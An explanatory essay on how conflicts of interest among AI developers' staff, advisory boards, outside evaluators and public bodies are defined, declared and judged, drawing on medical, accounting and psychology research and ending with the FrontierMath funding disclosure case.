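# Conflicts of interest in AI safety decisions: how AI developers, their advisory boards and public bodies declare and judge them

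## Conflicts of interest in AI safety decisions: the basic ideas

A conflict of interest arises when someone who owes other people a sound judgement also stands to gain or lose from what they decide. A doctor who owns a pharmacy has one whenever she writes a prescription. In AI, the judgement is usually about safety, such as whether a company may release a new model or whether its safeguards are good enough to keep the current one in use. The term describes the person's situation and does not mean that they judged wrongly.

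Several kinds of people make these judgements. Staff at the developer, the company that builds the model, run tests and write up the results. Its directors can approve or delay a release, and at some companies a trust helps choose the directors. Some companies appoint advisory councils of outsiders, whose advice they can normally ignore. Outside evaluators test the models or review the developer's safety claims, and public bodies also do some testing and advise governments. Many of these people have ties to the developers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff. The developers also still largely decide what to test, who tests it, who pays and what the public hears.

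### The definition

The usual definition comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers had extensive ties to drug companies. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. A committee that included Thompson revised the wording for the US Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), which defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of such influence.

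The primary interest is the duty that the judgement should serve. For a doctor, it is the patient's welfare, and for someone reviewing an AI model, it is a correct view of the model's safety. Secondary interests are whatever else the person stands to gain or lose, and most of them are respectable. A safety researcher's salary, for example, is acceptable as long as it does not influence her findings. The National Academies' chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* explains that policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate fairly than ambition or friendship. The chapter does not treat money as more corrupting.

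The law professor Marc Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, prefers an older legal definition to this one. Under it, a person has a conflict of interest when she has an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and also has incentives or divided loyalties that encourage her to breach it. He thinks that talk of two "interests" makes a duty sound like one preference among others, and that "tends to" invites a demand for proof of influence. The 2009 wording largely answers the second objection, since it requires only a risk. Including divided loyalties is still useful, because someone who sits on both a developer's board and a government's AI panel has two duties that can conflict, even if she owns no shares.

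### Conflict, bias and corruption

People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that they are honest. The Ash Center's *Avoiding Conflict over Conflicts of Interest*, a summary of work by Archon Fung and Thompson, lists this reply among the common mistakes, because people can deceive themselves about their motives. Pointing out a conflict also need not imply dishonesty, because a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest had any effect.

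The National Academies' chapter gives two reasons for not investigating whether an interest actually influenced a decision: outsiders can rarely establish motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Judging the decision on its merits is also difficult. Most of the people it affects can't assess it, and the experts who can may not be able to until after the damage is done. This difficulty is considerable when the decision is whether to release an AI model, because the evidence often supports more than one answer.

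If the shares actually distort the judgement, the problem is no longer a conflict of interest. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, calls it a different kind of offence, which may be negligence, scientific misconduct or bribery. Such cases need investigators and hearings, whereas someone only has to notice a conflict of interest and deal with it, preferably before the decision.

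Many policies also distinguish between actual, potential and perceived conflicts. In ordinary use, an actual conflict bears on a decision the person is making now. A potential conflict would become actual if the person's duties changed. For example, a university researcher who owns shares in an AI developer has a potential conflict until someone asks her to review the developer's model. A perceived conflict is one that an onlooker would suspect, rightly or wrongly. Thompson would drop the contrast between "actual" and "perceived" because onlookers can't see motives, so every conflict is partly a matter of appearance. The contrast also suggests that a conflict is harmless until someone proves influence. But he also worries about the opposite error of treating anything an uninformed person finds suspicious as grounds for an accusation. The Ash Center's summary describes a rule that was too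 broad. It kept an education economist from working on US student loan policy because she, like tens of millions of Americans, had a student loan.

Accountants still consider appearances, but they use a test to judge them. Their international ethics board, IESBA (2025), asks whether a reasonable and informed third party would be likely to conclude that someone's integrity or objectivity had been compromised. This deals fairly well with Thompson's second worry, because suspicions based on ignorance of the facts don't count.

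### What people around AI stand to gain or lose

The first financial ties to consider are shares and options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it, and recommends that auditors have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. Salaries, consulting fees and research grants also tie people to a developer, though a grant to a whole institution usually worries ethics committees less than a fee to one person.

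Free computing and access to models are less familiar kinds of interest, but they can matter more than a fee to a researcher who studies a company's models, because she can't do the work without them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access and in what form. Rodwin also counts employment among the rewards that can create a conflict, but someone who hopes for a job has little to write on a form until there is an offer.

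Family ties and friendships can also create conflicts of interest. The law typically treats a close relative's financial interest as the person's own, and Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators step aside if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in the company. People disagree about whether reputation and prior public positions also count.

### Do convictions count?

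A reviewer may have argued in print for ten years that advanced AI will probably end in catastrophe, or that such fears are nonsense. Rodwin would say that this does not give her a conflict of interest. If every source of bias counted as a conflict, everyone would have one and the term would be useless.

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, reach the same answer with three rules of thumb. First, a person can at least in theory get rid of a conflict, for example by selling her shares, but she can't get rid of her training. Second, a conflict pushes in a consistent direction, as when sponsored research favours the sponsor, whereas a scientist can seek fame on either side of a question. Third, a conflict can affect far more than one person's work, since a sponsor can pay for a whole body of research. They say personal relationships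 can still be conflicts, because people predictably help their friends. They also cite an analysis of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees from which experts had stepped aside over "intellectual" conflicts. Every such recusal was followed by a decision that favoured industry, and none of the experts had been excluded for supporting a product, though this doesn't prove that the recusals changed the outcomes.

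Others want the definition to include convictions. Rodwin describes their views in order to reject them. Richard Saver would regulate career ambition and intellectual passion along with money. Gordon Guyatt holds that a scientist who ran a trial of two drugs has a conflict of interest when she later helps write the guideline on them. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, add that status and recognition may motivate people more than money does and are often intertwined with it.

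For AI, the rule about direction looks like the weakest part of Bero and Grundy's case. Anyone who has read a reviewer's essays can guess which way she leans, even if convictions cancel out across the field. They may not cancel out, either. Kalkar and colleagues pass on a warning that evaluators and developers' staff share so many social ties and ideas about risk that the field could become a "monoculture". Bero and Grundy are persuasive on the remedy. A panel can balance a known pessimist with a known optimist, but nobody would try to balance a shareholder with a short seller. So there is a good case for asking reviewers to declare their public positions and for considering those positions when choosing panels, but a much weaker one for making reviewers recuse themselves over them.

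### Five threats to independence

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) sorts threats to a professional's judgement into five categories, which include interests that a check for financial ties would miss. Each category has an easy parallel in AI.

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the judgement. A testing firm that hopes for another contract next year has a reason to go easy on the developer that would award it.
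- Self-review: someone fails to assess properly an earlier judgement or piece of work of her own, or of a colleague. The team that built a model's safeguards may have to decide whether they are strong enough. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, warns that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves, and quotes a comment that self-certification by developers is "a clear conflict of interest".
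- Advocacy: someone promotes a client's position until her objectivity suffers. A consultant might assure legislators, on a developer's behalf, that its models are safe, and then join a panel that reviews one.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes someone too sympathetic or too trusting. An evaluator may be checking the work of people who were her colleagues until last year.
- Intimidation: pressure, real or perceived, deters someone from acting objectively. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes researchers who risk their access to a model, or a legal threat, by probing it. One of them might well soften a finding.

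One situation can produce several threats at once. *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022), from the accountants' federation IFAC, gives the example of a director who has to decide whether to investigate troubling emails. Large bonuses give him a reason not to, he trusts the chief executive, and the chief executive has told him to do "whatever it takes".

### Four steps, and an invented reviewer

Thompson sorts the responses to a conflict into disclosure, management and prohibition. IESBA requires accountants to identify a threat, evaluate it, address it, and reassess it when the facts change. Combined, these approaches give four steps. First, the person declares her interests. Second, someone adjudicates, deciding whether an interest is a conflict and what should follow. Third comes management, which can mean recusal (stepping out of the decision), sale of the holding, a waiver (formal permission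 to take part anyway) or removal from the role. Fourth, someone checks that all this happened. Thompson thinks that without sustained, independent oversight, managing a conflict soon amounts to permitting it.

Joan, an invented reviewer, worked for a developer for three years, left 18 months ago and now earns $200,000 a year elsewhere. She sits on a panel of five that must advise whether the developer may release its new model. She still holds 20,000 options, each of which lets her buy a share for $10. The shares last sold at $60, so on paper the options are worth 20,000 × ($60 − $10), or $1 million. If the share price would rise to $66 on a release and fall to $54 on a delay, her options would be worth $1.12 million after a release and $880,000 after a delay. The difference is $240,000, more than she earns in a year.

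Joan should declare the number of options and the purchase price, because the total value can mislead. With a purchase price of $50, her holding would be worth only $200,000 today, but the difference in its value between release and delay would still be $240,000. The look-back period, which is how far into the past the form reaches, also matters. A form that covers twelve months would include the options, which she still holds, but miss the job. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how US audit firms put their relevant relationships in writing before each engagement and every year after that.

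The panel's ethics officer adjudicates, because if Joan did it herself, that would be self-determination. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls a ban on everyone with a past tie to a developer impractical and undesirable, so the officer has to weigh the case. The National Academies' chapter suggests asking how likely undue influence is and how serious the harm would be. The sum is large next to Joan's salary, her tie to the company is long, and "safe enough" leaves her plenty of discretion. A wrong answer could affect every user of the model, and nobody reviews the panel's advice before the company acts on it. There is no formula for combining these factors, but the officer finds a serious conflict. If Joan had held 200 options, the gap would have been $2,400, and the officer might reasonably have granted a waiver with written reasons.

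The officer now has to manage the conflict. Selling Joan's stake would end her financial interest, though not her old friendships, but the company is private and won't let holders sell for another six months, and the vote is in two weeks. Removing her from the panel would make sense if it reviewed only this developer, but it reviews a dozen. The remaining option is recusal, so Joan answers technical questions in writing and leaves before the others discuss the release. Thompson describes a similar compromise for a scientist with a patent on a drug, who does not lead the trial but may advise on the dose.

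The other four vote three to one for release. Three months later an auditor compares Joan's declaration with the company's option records, confirms from the minutes that she left the room, and asks whether anything has changed. The developer has since offered her a job, so she needs to file a new declaration. The auditor also notes that the panel would have backed the release whichever way Joan voted. If she had taken part and the others had split two to two, her vote would have decided the outcome, and nobody, perhaps not even Joan, could have said afterwards whether the $240,000 had influenced it.

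## How a financial interest changes a judgement

Psychologists who study conflicts of interest think a reviewer like Joan can rarely find out by asking herself whether her stock options influenced her. On their account, someone with a stake in the answer usually reads the evidence in a way that favours her side without noticing, and then reports what she sincerely believes, rather than deciding to shade her answer.

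Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, distinguish automatic from controlled thinking. Automatic thinking is fast, effortless and hard to inspect, like recognising a face. Controlled thinking is slow and takes effort, but people can describe its steps, as when they list the costs and benefits of moving house. Moore and Loewenstein argue that self-interest mostly works through automatic thinking and professional duty through controlled thinking. The interest therefore acts early, affecting which facts come to mind and which ones people scrutinise. Drawing on the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, they say that people ask whether they can believe a welcome conclusion, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. A reviewer who would profit from a release may check both the reassuring and the alarming test results, and feel thorough,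 while holding the alarming ones to a higher standard.

A financial interest can also change a judgement gradually. An auditor who lets a borderline item through one year can't object to it the next without admitting the first mistake. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls its version of the theory "moral seduction", because professionals often don't realise how far a conflict has compromised them.

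Moore and Loewenstein allow for exceptions to their theory. They mention stock analysts who recommended shares to investors while selling their own, and who were quite cynical about it in their emails. Some of the research behind the theory is shaky, including work on goals that people pursue without awareness, a field in which several famous results later failed to replicate. The narrower claim, that taking a side distorts how people weigh evidence, has better support because researchers have tested it by assigning people to sides at random.

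### Reading a case from one side

The best-known of these experiments used a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony and had one play the motorcyclist and the other the driver. A judge had read the same pages and awarded $30,560, but the students didn't know the figure. Each student guessed the award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and stated what a neutral outsider would consider a fair settlement. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. The student playing the driver started with $10, and each real dollar stood for $10,000 in the lawsuit.

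Both sides lost money if they failed to agree. They submitted bids every five minutes, and each paid $5,000 in notional legal fees whenever the bids didn't overlap (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, lecture notes). If they never agreed, the judge's award took effect and each side owed $25,000 in fees. The motorcyclist then went home with 56 cents and the driver with $4.44, which together was half the original money.

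The experimenters varied only when the students learned their roles. Some knew their roles before they read the file. Others read it, guessed the award and judged what was fair before they found out which side they were on. Among pairs who knew their roles first, the motorcyclists' guesses exceeded the drivers' by about $18,600 on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles later, the gap was about $6,900, and only 6% failed to settle. The $6,900 gap must have been chance, because these students guessed before they knew their roles.

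In earlier experiments, students who made self-serving guesses also settled less often, but stubbornness might have caused both. This experiment rules that out because everyone bargained for one side over the same money, and the groups differed only in whether they knew their side when they read the evidence. People apparently find it easier to read a file in a biased way than to revise a fair estimate they have already made.

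The size of the effect is much less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role first again reduced settlements, but by far less than in 1995, and their Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. They still count the replication as a success, which seems generous. Their most useful result is that the way participants weighed the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the whole effect on settlement.

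Other designs give stronger results. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had law students argue an insider-trading case in class, in groups with one advocate for each side and one judge. He then asked them who would win in the Supreme Court. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. The students who had played judges fell in between. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less and had nothing to gain from either answer. Reminding some students that he now wanted their opinion as a "neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

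Spamann's method also shows why this bias is so hard to catch in one person. Nobody knows the correct probability that the government would win, so nobody can prove that any single prediction is biased. But the two groups read the same material and people were assigned to them at random, so a large gap between their predictions shows that at least one group was wrong, though it doesn't show which.

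Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, examined how taking a side changes the way people rate evidence. They first asked 149 students in Bonn to rate evidence in harmless settings, such as how far to trust a bystander who was 95% sure she had seen a particular person bringing flowers to a colleague. The students then acted as interns for either the prosecution or the defence in a theft case with similar evidence. After sketching a plea for 20 minutes, they predicted what a real court had decided, with a €5 bonus if they were right. Those on the prosecution's side predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often than those on the defence's. When the students rated the evidence again, their ratings had moved to support their side, mainly because they gave less weight to evidence that contradicted it.

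Engel and Glöckner note that such shifts can fade with time, so a cooling-off period might help someone who has left a role. It would do less for a shareholder, who has a stake in the outcome for as long as she holds her shares.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy in the laboratory, using the motorcycle case with 49 pairs of business students. They asked half of the students to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. Only one of the 23 pairs who made lists failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs who did not. The average gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award was about $4,700 with lists and $21,800 without. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped, because they expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune. However, the instructions for the lists also warned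 plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and defendants that judges often award more than defendants expect, which more or less told each side how to correct its guess.

### Paying people to be accurate

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people could judge impartially if they had a good enough reason to. It put 112 volunteers in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent advising each. The agents first gave their advice openly. Each then sent the experimenters a private valuation, which they were told to make as impartial as they could. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of that figure.

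In private, the sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Many suspected that their role had affected their valuation, but they underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but their valuations were on average $4.2 million below the professors'. In a follow-up experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation, but only 25% were.

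Some agents received a flat $9, others earned more if their client got a better price, and a third group hoped the client would reward them with future business. These arrangements made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations, and even those on the flat fee favoured their client. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a partisan affected private beliefs more than money did.

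That conclusion is tentative, because the experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six combinations of role and pay, and could have missed anything but a large effect. Nor can payments of a few dollars show how $240,000 would affect a judgement. The hope of future business did change what agents did in public. Only 17% of the agents with that hope endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others, and two-thirds of the revisions they suggested made the valuation more extreme in the client's favour.

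Some of the agents' private bias may also have come from wanting to stay consistent with the advice they had just given openly. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly. Which explanation is right hardly matters for a safety reviewer, who may also have to judge a model after publicly defending its developer.

Professionals showed a smaller effect. In another experiment in the same paper, auditors from a large accounting firm read five difficult cases and imagined working either for the company or for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Their own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant. These auditors had particular reason to be careful, because they had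 recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Moore and colleagues end with the example of Antonin Scalia, the US Supreme Court justice. In 2004 he refused to step aside from a case involving his friend Dick Cheney, then vice president, after the two had gone duck hunting together. Scalia replied that the nation was in trouble if people thought a justice "can be bought so cheap". That is a good answer to an accusation of bribery, but the experiments suggest that a conflict of interest can change a judgement without a bribe.

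### Tobacco reviews and drug trials

Outside the laboratory, people with interests tend to reach the conclusions that suit them. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) describe a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side compared local salaries with those in other districts, choosing comparisons that served its own interests, and this contributed to failed negotiations. Autor points out, though, that the negotiators may have chosen these comparisons as a tactic, without believing in them.

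Tobacco research shows the widest gap between the conclusions of authors with and without industry ties. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. When Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, date and peer-review status, industry ties were the only factor that predicted its conclusion. They estimated that the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with ties (confidence interval 16 to 477).

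Even a gap this enormous doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind. A tobacco company could read what scientists had already written and pay those whose views it liked, and scientists who doubted the harm would have been more willing to take the money. But the study shows that a reader could have predicted a review's verdict far better from its author's ties than from its quality, which is reason enough to want those ties declared.

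There are many more studies of drugs and medical devices, and the industry is less disreputable. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), an updated review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 75 papers that had compared company-funded studies with others. Company-funded studies had favourable results for effectiveness 27% more often, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. The evidence on harms was too limited to support a conclusion. The usual checks on how well a study was run did not explain the difference, and company-funded studies did somewhat better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment.

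Company-funded trials favour the sponsor's drug more often partly because companies pay for large trials when they already expect their drug to work. But this can't explain the results of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Heres and colleagues (2006) found that the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the company-funded trials. Their paper is titled *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, and these three drugs can't all be the best.

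Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, came closer to isolating the effect of sponsorship by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug appeared more effective when its manufacturer funded the trial. Measured differences in trial design and patients explained little of this effect. The failure to publish unfavourable trials seemed to explain more.

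None of these routes requires a researcher to misread her data. A sponsor can compare its drug with a weak rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, even if every scientist involved is scrupulous. The Cochrane figures therefore measure what happens when an interested company controls the research. They provide little evidence of how a shareholding affects one person's judgement. A developer that chose its own safety tests and published only some of them could get similar results even if all its staff were honest.

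### Votes on drug committees

Advisory committees come closer to Joan's position, because their members all vote on the same question after seeing the same evidence. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied 15,739 votes by 1,379 people who advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs between 1997 and 2011. If a member's only financial tie was to the company whose drug was under review, their odds of voting for it were about 1.5 times those of a member with no ties. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of voting in favour, that means a 60% chance.

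Members with ties to both the company and its competitors were not clearly more likely to vote for the company than members without ties. Their odds of doing so were 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The strongest result was for members who sat on an advisory board for the company alone, whose odds of voting for it were about five times those of members without ties.

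The figures for the two groups, 1.5 and 1.16, are close, and Pham-Kanter's significance levels imply margins of error wide enough for chance to explain the difference. The figures therefore don't establish that ties to several companies cancel out, though such ties might, since an expert who consults for the whole industry has less to lose from annoying one client. Selection could explain much of the advisory-board result, because companies invite doctors who think well of their products, and those doctors would probably have voted for the drugs anyway.

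A later review by Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020), *Association between Conflicts of Interest and Favourable Recommendations*, pooled studies of medical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and reviews. Overall, favourable recommendations were 26% more common where there were financial conflicts. In advisory committee reports alone they were 20% more common, though the margin of error just included no difference. So committees with financial conflicts are probably a little more likely to make favourable recommendations.

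A financial interest may not change a committee's decision. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, recounted the votes at FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 without the members who had conflicts. Most margins became less favourable to the drug, but the majority stayed the same at every meeting. Defenders of looser rules can fairly cite this, because excluding experts has drawbacks and did not change the outcomes in this recount. But a recount removes only the conflicted members' own votes, not the votes of colleagues they may have persuaded during the discussion.

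### Selection and influence

Almost none of the field evidence shows whether the interest influenced the judgement or whether companies selected people who already agreed with them. Selection alone can produce a strong link between money and opinion, even if the money changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 100 experts could review a model and 50 of them already think it safe. If the developer hires 20 of those 50 as consultants, all 20 consultants will call the model safe, compared with only 30 of the other 80 experts (37.5%).

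Random assignment is the cleanest way to tell whether a financial interest changed people's judgement or whether they chose the side they already agreed with. Researchers can rarely assign real financial interests at random, although one team did randomise how pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat got their work and pay. *More Than a Feelin'* (Knutson and colleagues, 2015) reports a psychological experiment that comes close. Psychological experts all received the same facts about a defendant, but those who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The experts could not have chosen their side, and their task of scoring a danger is roughly what a safety reviewer does.

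So financial interests do influence judgement, and selection probably adds a good deal to the effect in practice. The two call for different remedies. If Joan's options are influencing her judgement, she can sell them or leave the room. If the developer put her on the panel because she already thought its models were safe, selling the options would change nothing, and the remedy is to have someone else choose the panel. Staff also select themselves, because people who think a company is reckless are less likely to apply for a job there, and those who come to think so may leave. The remaining staff could therefore be unusually confident about the company's safety even if none of them owned shares.

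### What carries over to AI safety

The experiments used deliberately ambiguous cases. The lawsuit had no obvious answer, and the auditors' five problems involved unclear accounting rules. A reviewer who must forecast what an AI model will do once millions of people use it faces similar ambiguity, and could give a worrying test result too little weight without making what a colleague would call a mistake.

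Experience may not correct a judgement biased by a financial interest. Babcock and colleagues argue that litigants would have to lose many trials before they suspected their own judgement, since it is easier to blame the judge. A safety reviewer may get even less feedback. If one reviewer thinks that each release carries a 1% chance of disaster and another thinks it is 0.1%, they can learn almost nothing about who is right from ten releases without a disaster, because the probability of such a run is about 90% on the first estimate and about 99% on the second. The second reviewer could underestimate the risk tenfold for her whole career without ever seeing a disaster.

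Some safety judgements can be checked quickly. If a reviewer declares that a safeguard blocks a known kind of attack, outsiders with access can try the attack the same day. Accountability may reduce bias where other people can observe the outcome, according to an article in Scientific American. It would therefore help to break a broad verdict such as "safe enough" into narrower claims that someone could check soon, although the most serious risks may be the hardest to break up in this way.

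Two laboratory findings suggest precautions that would take little effort. A panel could ask each member to write down the strongest reasons against their own view before the discussion starts, as the business students did. Evaluators could score test results before learning which company's model produced them. Neither precaution would do much about the bias of an employee, who already knows whose model it is, and there is no good reason to expect a reduction as large as the one in the motorcycle case.

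The effect sizes found in laboratory experiments and drug research do not carry over to AI. The laboratory stakes were a few dollars, while some people in AI hold equity worth more than they could otherwise earn in decades. That could make the bias much stronger, or it could make the conflict so obvious that they and everyone around them take more care. Drug researchers could also compare company-funded studies with studies that no company had paid for. In AI, it would be difficult to find enough independent reviewers to measure the difference, because the pool of evaluators is small and developers control access to the models.

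It is also harder to predict which decision a financial interest will favour. An employee with shares usually gains from a release, but a bad accident could ruin the company, so a long-term shareholder has some financial reason for caution. Someone with shares in a rival might gain from a delay. Even if Pham-Kanter's result about multiple ties is right, it would apply only when a panel is judging one company's product. Someone with shares in every frontier developer may not favour any of them, but still has an interest in whether governments restrict the whole industry.

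The reassuring result about drug committees may be the least applicable to AI companies. About 13 members voted on a typical question in Pham-Kanter's data, and one or two biased votes don't change the outcome when the majority is large. A company's decision to release a model may rest with a handful of executives or a single chief executive, so one person's bias could decide it.

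## Declaring an interest

Most systems for handling conflicts of interest start with a form, because people can't weigh an interest they don't know about. Medical journals have the most experience with these forms. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes one on which authors list their ties under 13 headings, from grants and consulting fees to stock options and seats on advisory boards. An older version left authors to decide which of their ties might look like a conflict. Readers now decide, because people disagree about which ties matter, as the committee explains in *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*.

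The general science journal PNAS and NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, each have their own rules. The PNAS column below gives the policy in *Editorial and Journal Policies* as it stood in January 2022. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the same 48-month period as still in force this December.

| | ICMJE form | PNAS | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
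| Support for the work itself | All of it, with no time limit | All funding sources | Past 36 months |
| Other financial ties | Past 36 months | Past 48 months | Past 36 months |
| Minimum value | None | "Substantive" shareholdings; $10,000 or 5% as an example | None |
| Relatives | No separate item | Spouse or partner, dependent children | No separate item |
| Free equipment or computing | Equipment, materials, services | No separate item | Donated hardware, cloud computing |
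| Job talks | No separate item | No separate item | Only pay already promised |
| Who sees it | Editors and readers | Editors and readers | Readers of accepted papers |

### Field by field

A percentage threshold is nearly useless for a large AI developer. If the company is worth $500 billion, a 5% stake is worth $25 billion. A threshold in dollars works better, but options can fall below it. If Joan's purchase price had been $60, the current share price, her options would have been worth nothing on paper, but she would still have gained from a release. Having no minimum is simpler, and whoever reads the form can ignore the trivial entries.

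Look-back periods at the big journals run from three years at Nature to five at Science, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). Any of these would cover Joan's old job, which ended 18 months ago. A fixed period is easy to check but somewhat arbitrary. In *Competing Interests*, the publisher Springer also requires authors to report older ties that people could reasonably think had influenced the work.

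The forms differ most on relatives. The medical editors' original form had a section for spouses and young children, but the current one has no such item, so an author would have to declare a husband's shares under "other" interests. PNAS includes partners and dependent children. Neither has an item for siblings, such as a sister who runs a developer's safety team, although both include instructions to declare personal ties that might look like a conflict.

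All three policies cover past consulting, but none has a question about discussions of a future job. NeurIPS tells authors to list money "paid or promised", which would include a signed offer but not a series of interviews. Some forms for evaluators have the same gap. Bak-Coleman points to an assessment of Anthropic that followed AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators. It included a truthful "No" to a question about simultaneous employment, although one evaluator was discussing a job at Anthropic. Forms could close this gap with a question about whether the person has applied for, discussed or been offered work with the developer in the past year.

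Free access is harder to declare. A researcher who runs her experiments on donated cloud credits should list them under the NeurIPS rules, and probably on the medical form too. But she may care more about whether the developer will invite her back, and nobody has paid her anything yet. Funders' holdings are also easy to miss. An author may name the foundation that paid for her work without knowing that its founder owns a large stake in a developer. The foundation is better placed than she is to report that stake.

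The timing of a declaration matters as much as its content. PNAS collects declarations at submission, so editors have them when deciding on a paper, and prints any competing interests in a footnote. NeurIPS reviews papers anonymously and requires declarations only in the final version, after acceptance, so they can't affect the decision. NeurIPS reviewers list their employers and part-time consulting over the past three years, their close relatives and their recent co-authors, and the software avoids assigning them papers that match any of these. This works well for jobs and friendships, but there is no field for a reviewer's shares in a company where she never worked.

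A declaration attached to one paper needs changing only to correct it, but a panel member who reviews models all year needs to update her form whenever her interests change, as Joan had to when the developer offered her a job.

### A full declaration

A good recent example is *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a July paper from RAND, a US research organisation, and several partners. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which tests and audits AI models for developers and governments, and two of them founded the company and own equity in it. The paper's conflict-of-interest statement lists the recommendations that could bring Irregular more business and discloses that Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop behind the paper. A fourth author co-founded a start-up that sells monitoring tools for AI agents, and the statement treats him the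 same way. RAND gave the whole text to the peer reviewers and asked them to look for recommendations that favoured the authors' companies.

This statement is far more useful than "three authors work for Irregular", because readers learn which parts of the paper to check. The paper ranks specifications for security red-teaming, or simulated attacks, second of all its priorities for cost-effectiveness, and auditing protocols seventh for importance. Irregular sells both services. Readers of the statement will want to know how the workshop arrived at those rankings.

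Even so, the statement covers only four of the 12 authors and gives no amounts. The affiliations under the title show that another author works for Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, but readers have to work out for themselves which recommendations might help the company.

### FrontierMath

The best-known failure to declare an interest in AI testing concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch AI kept the problems secret because a model trained on the answers can score well without being good at mathematics. It had contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email about the problems.

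On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. Earlier models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on the benchmark drew attention to this in a post on the web forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and according to the post Epoch AI had not told them about OpenAI's role, even after the o3 announcement. Most of them apparently believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

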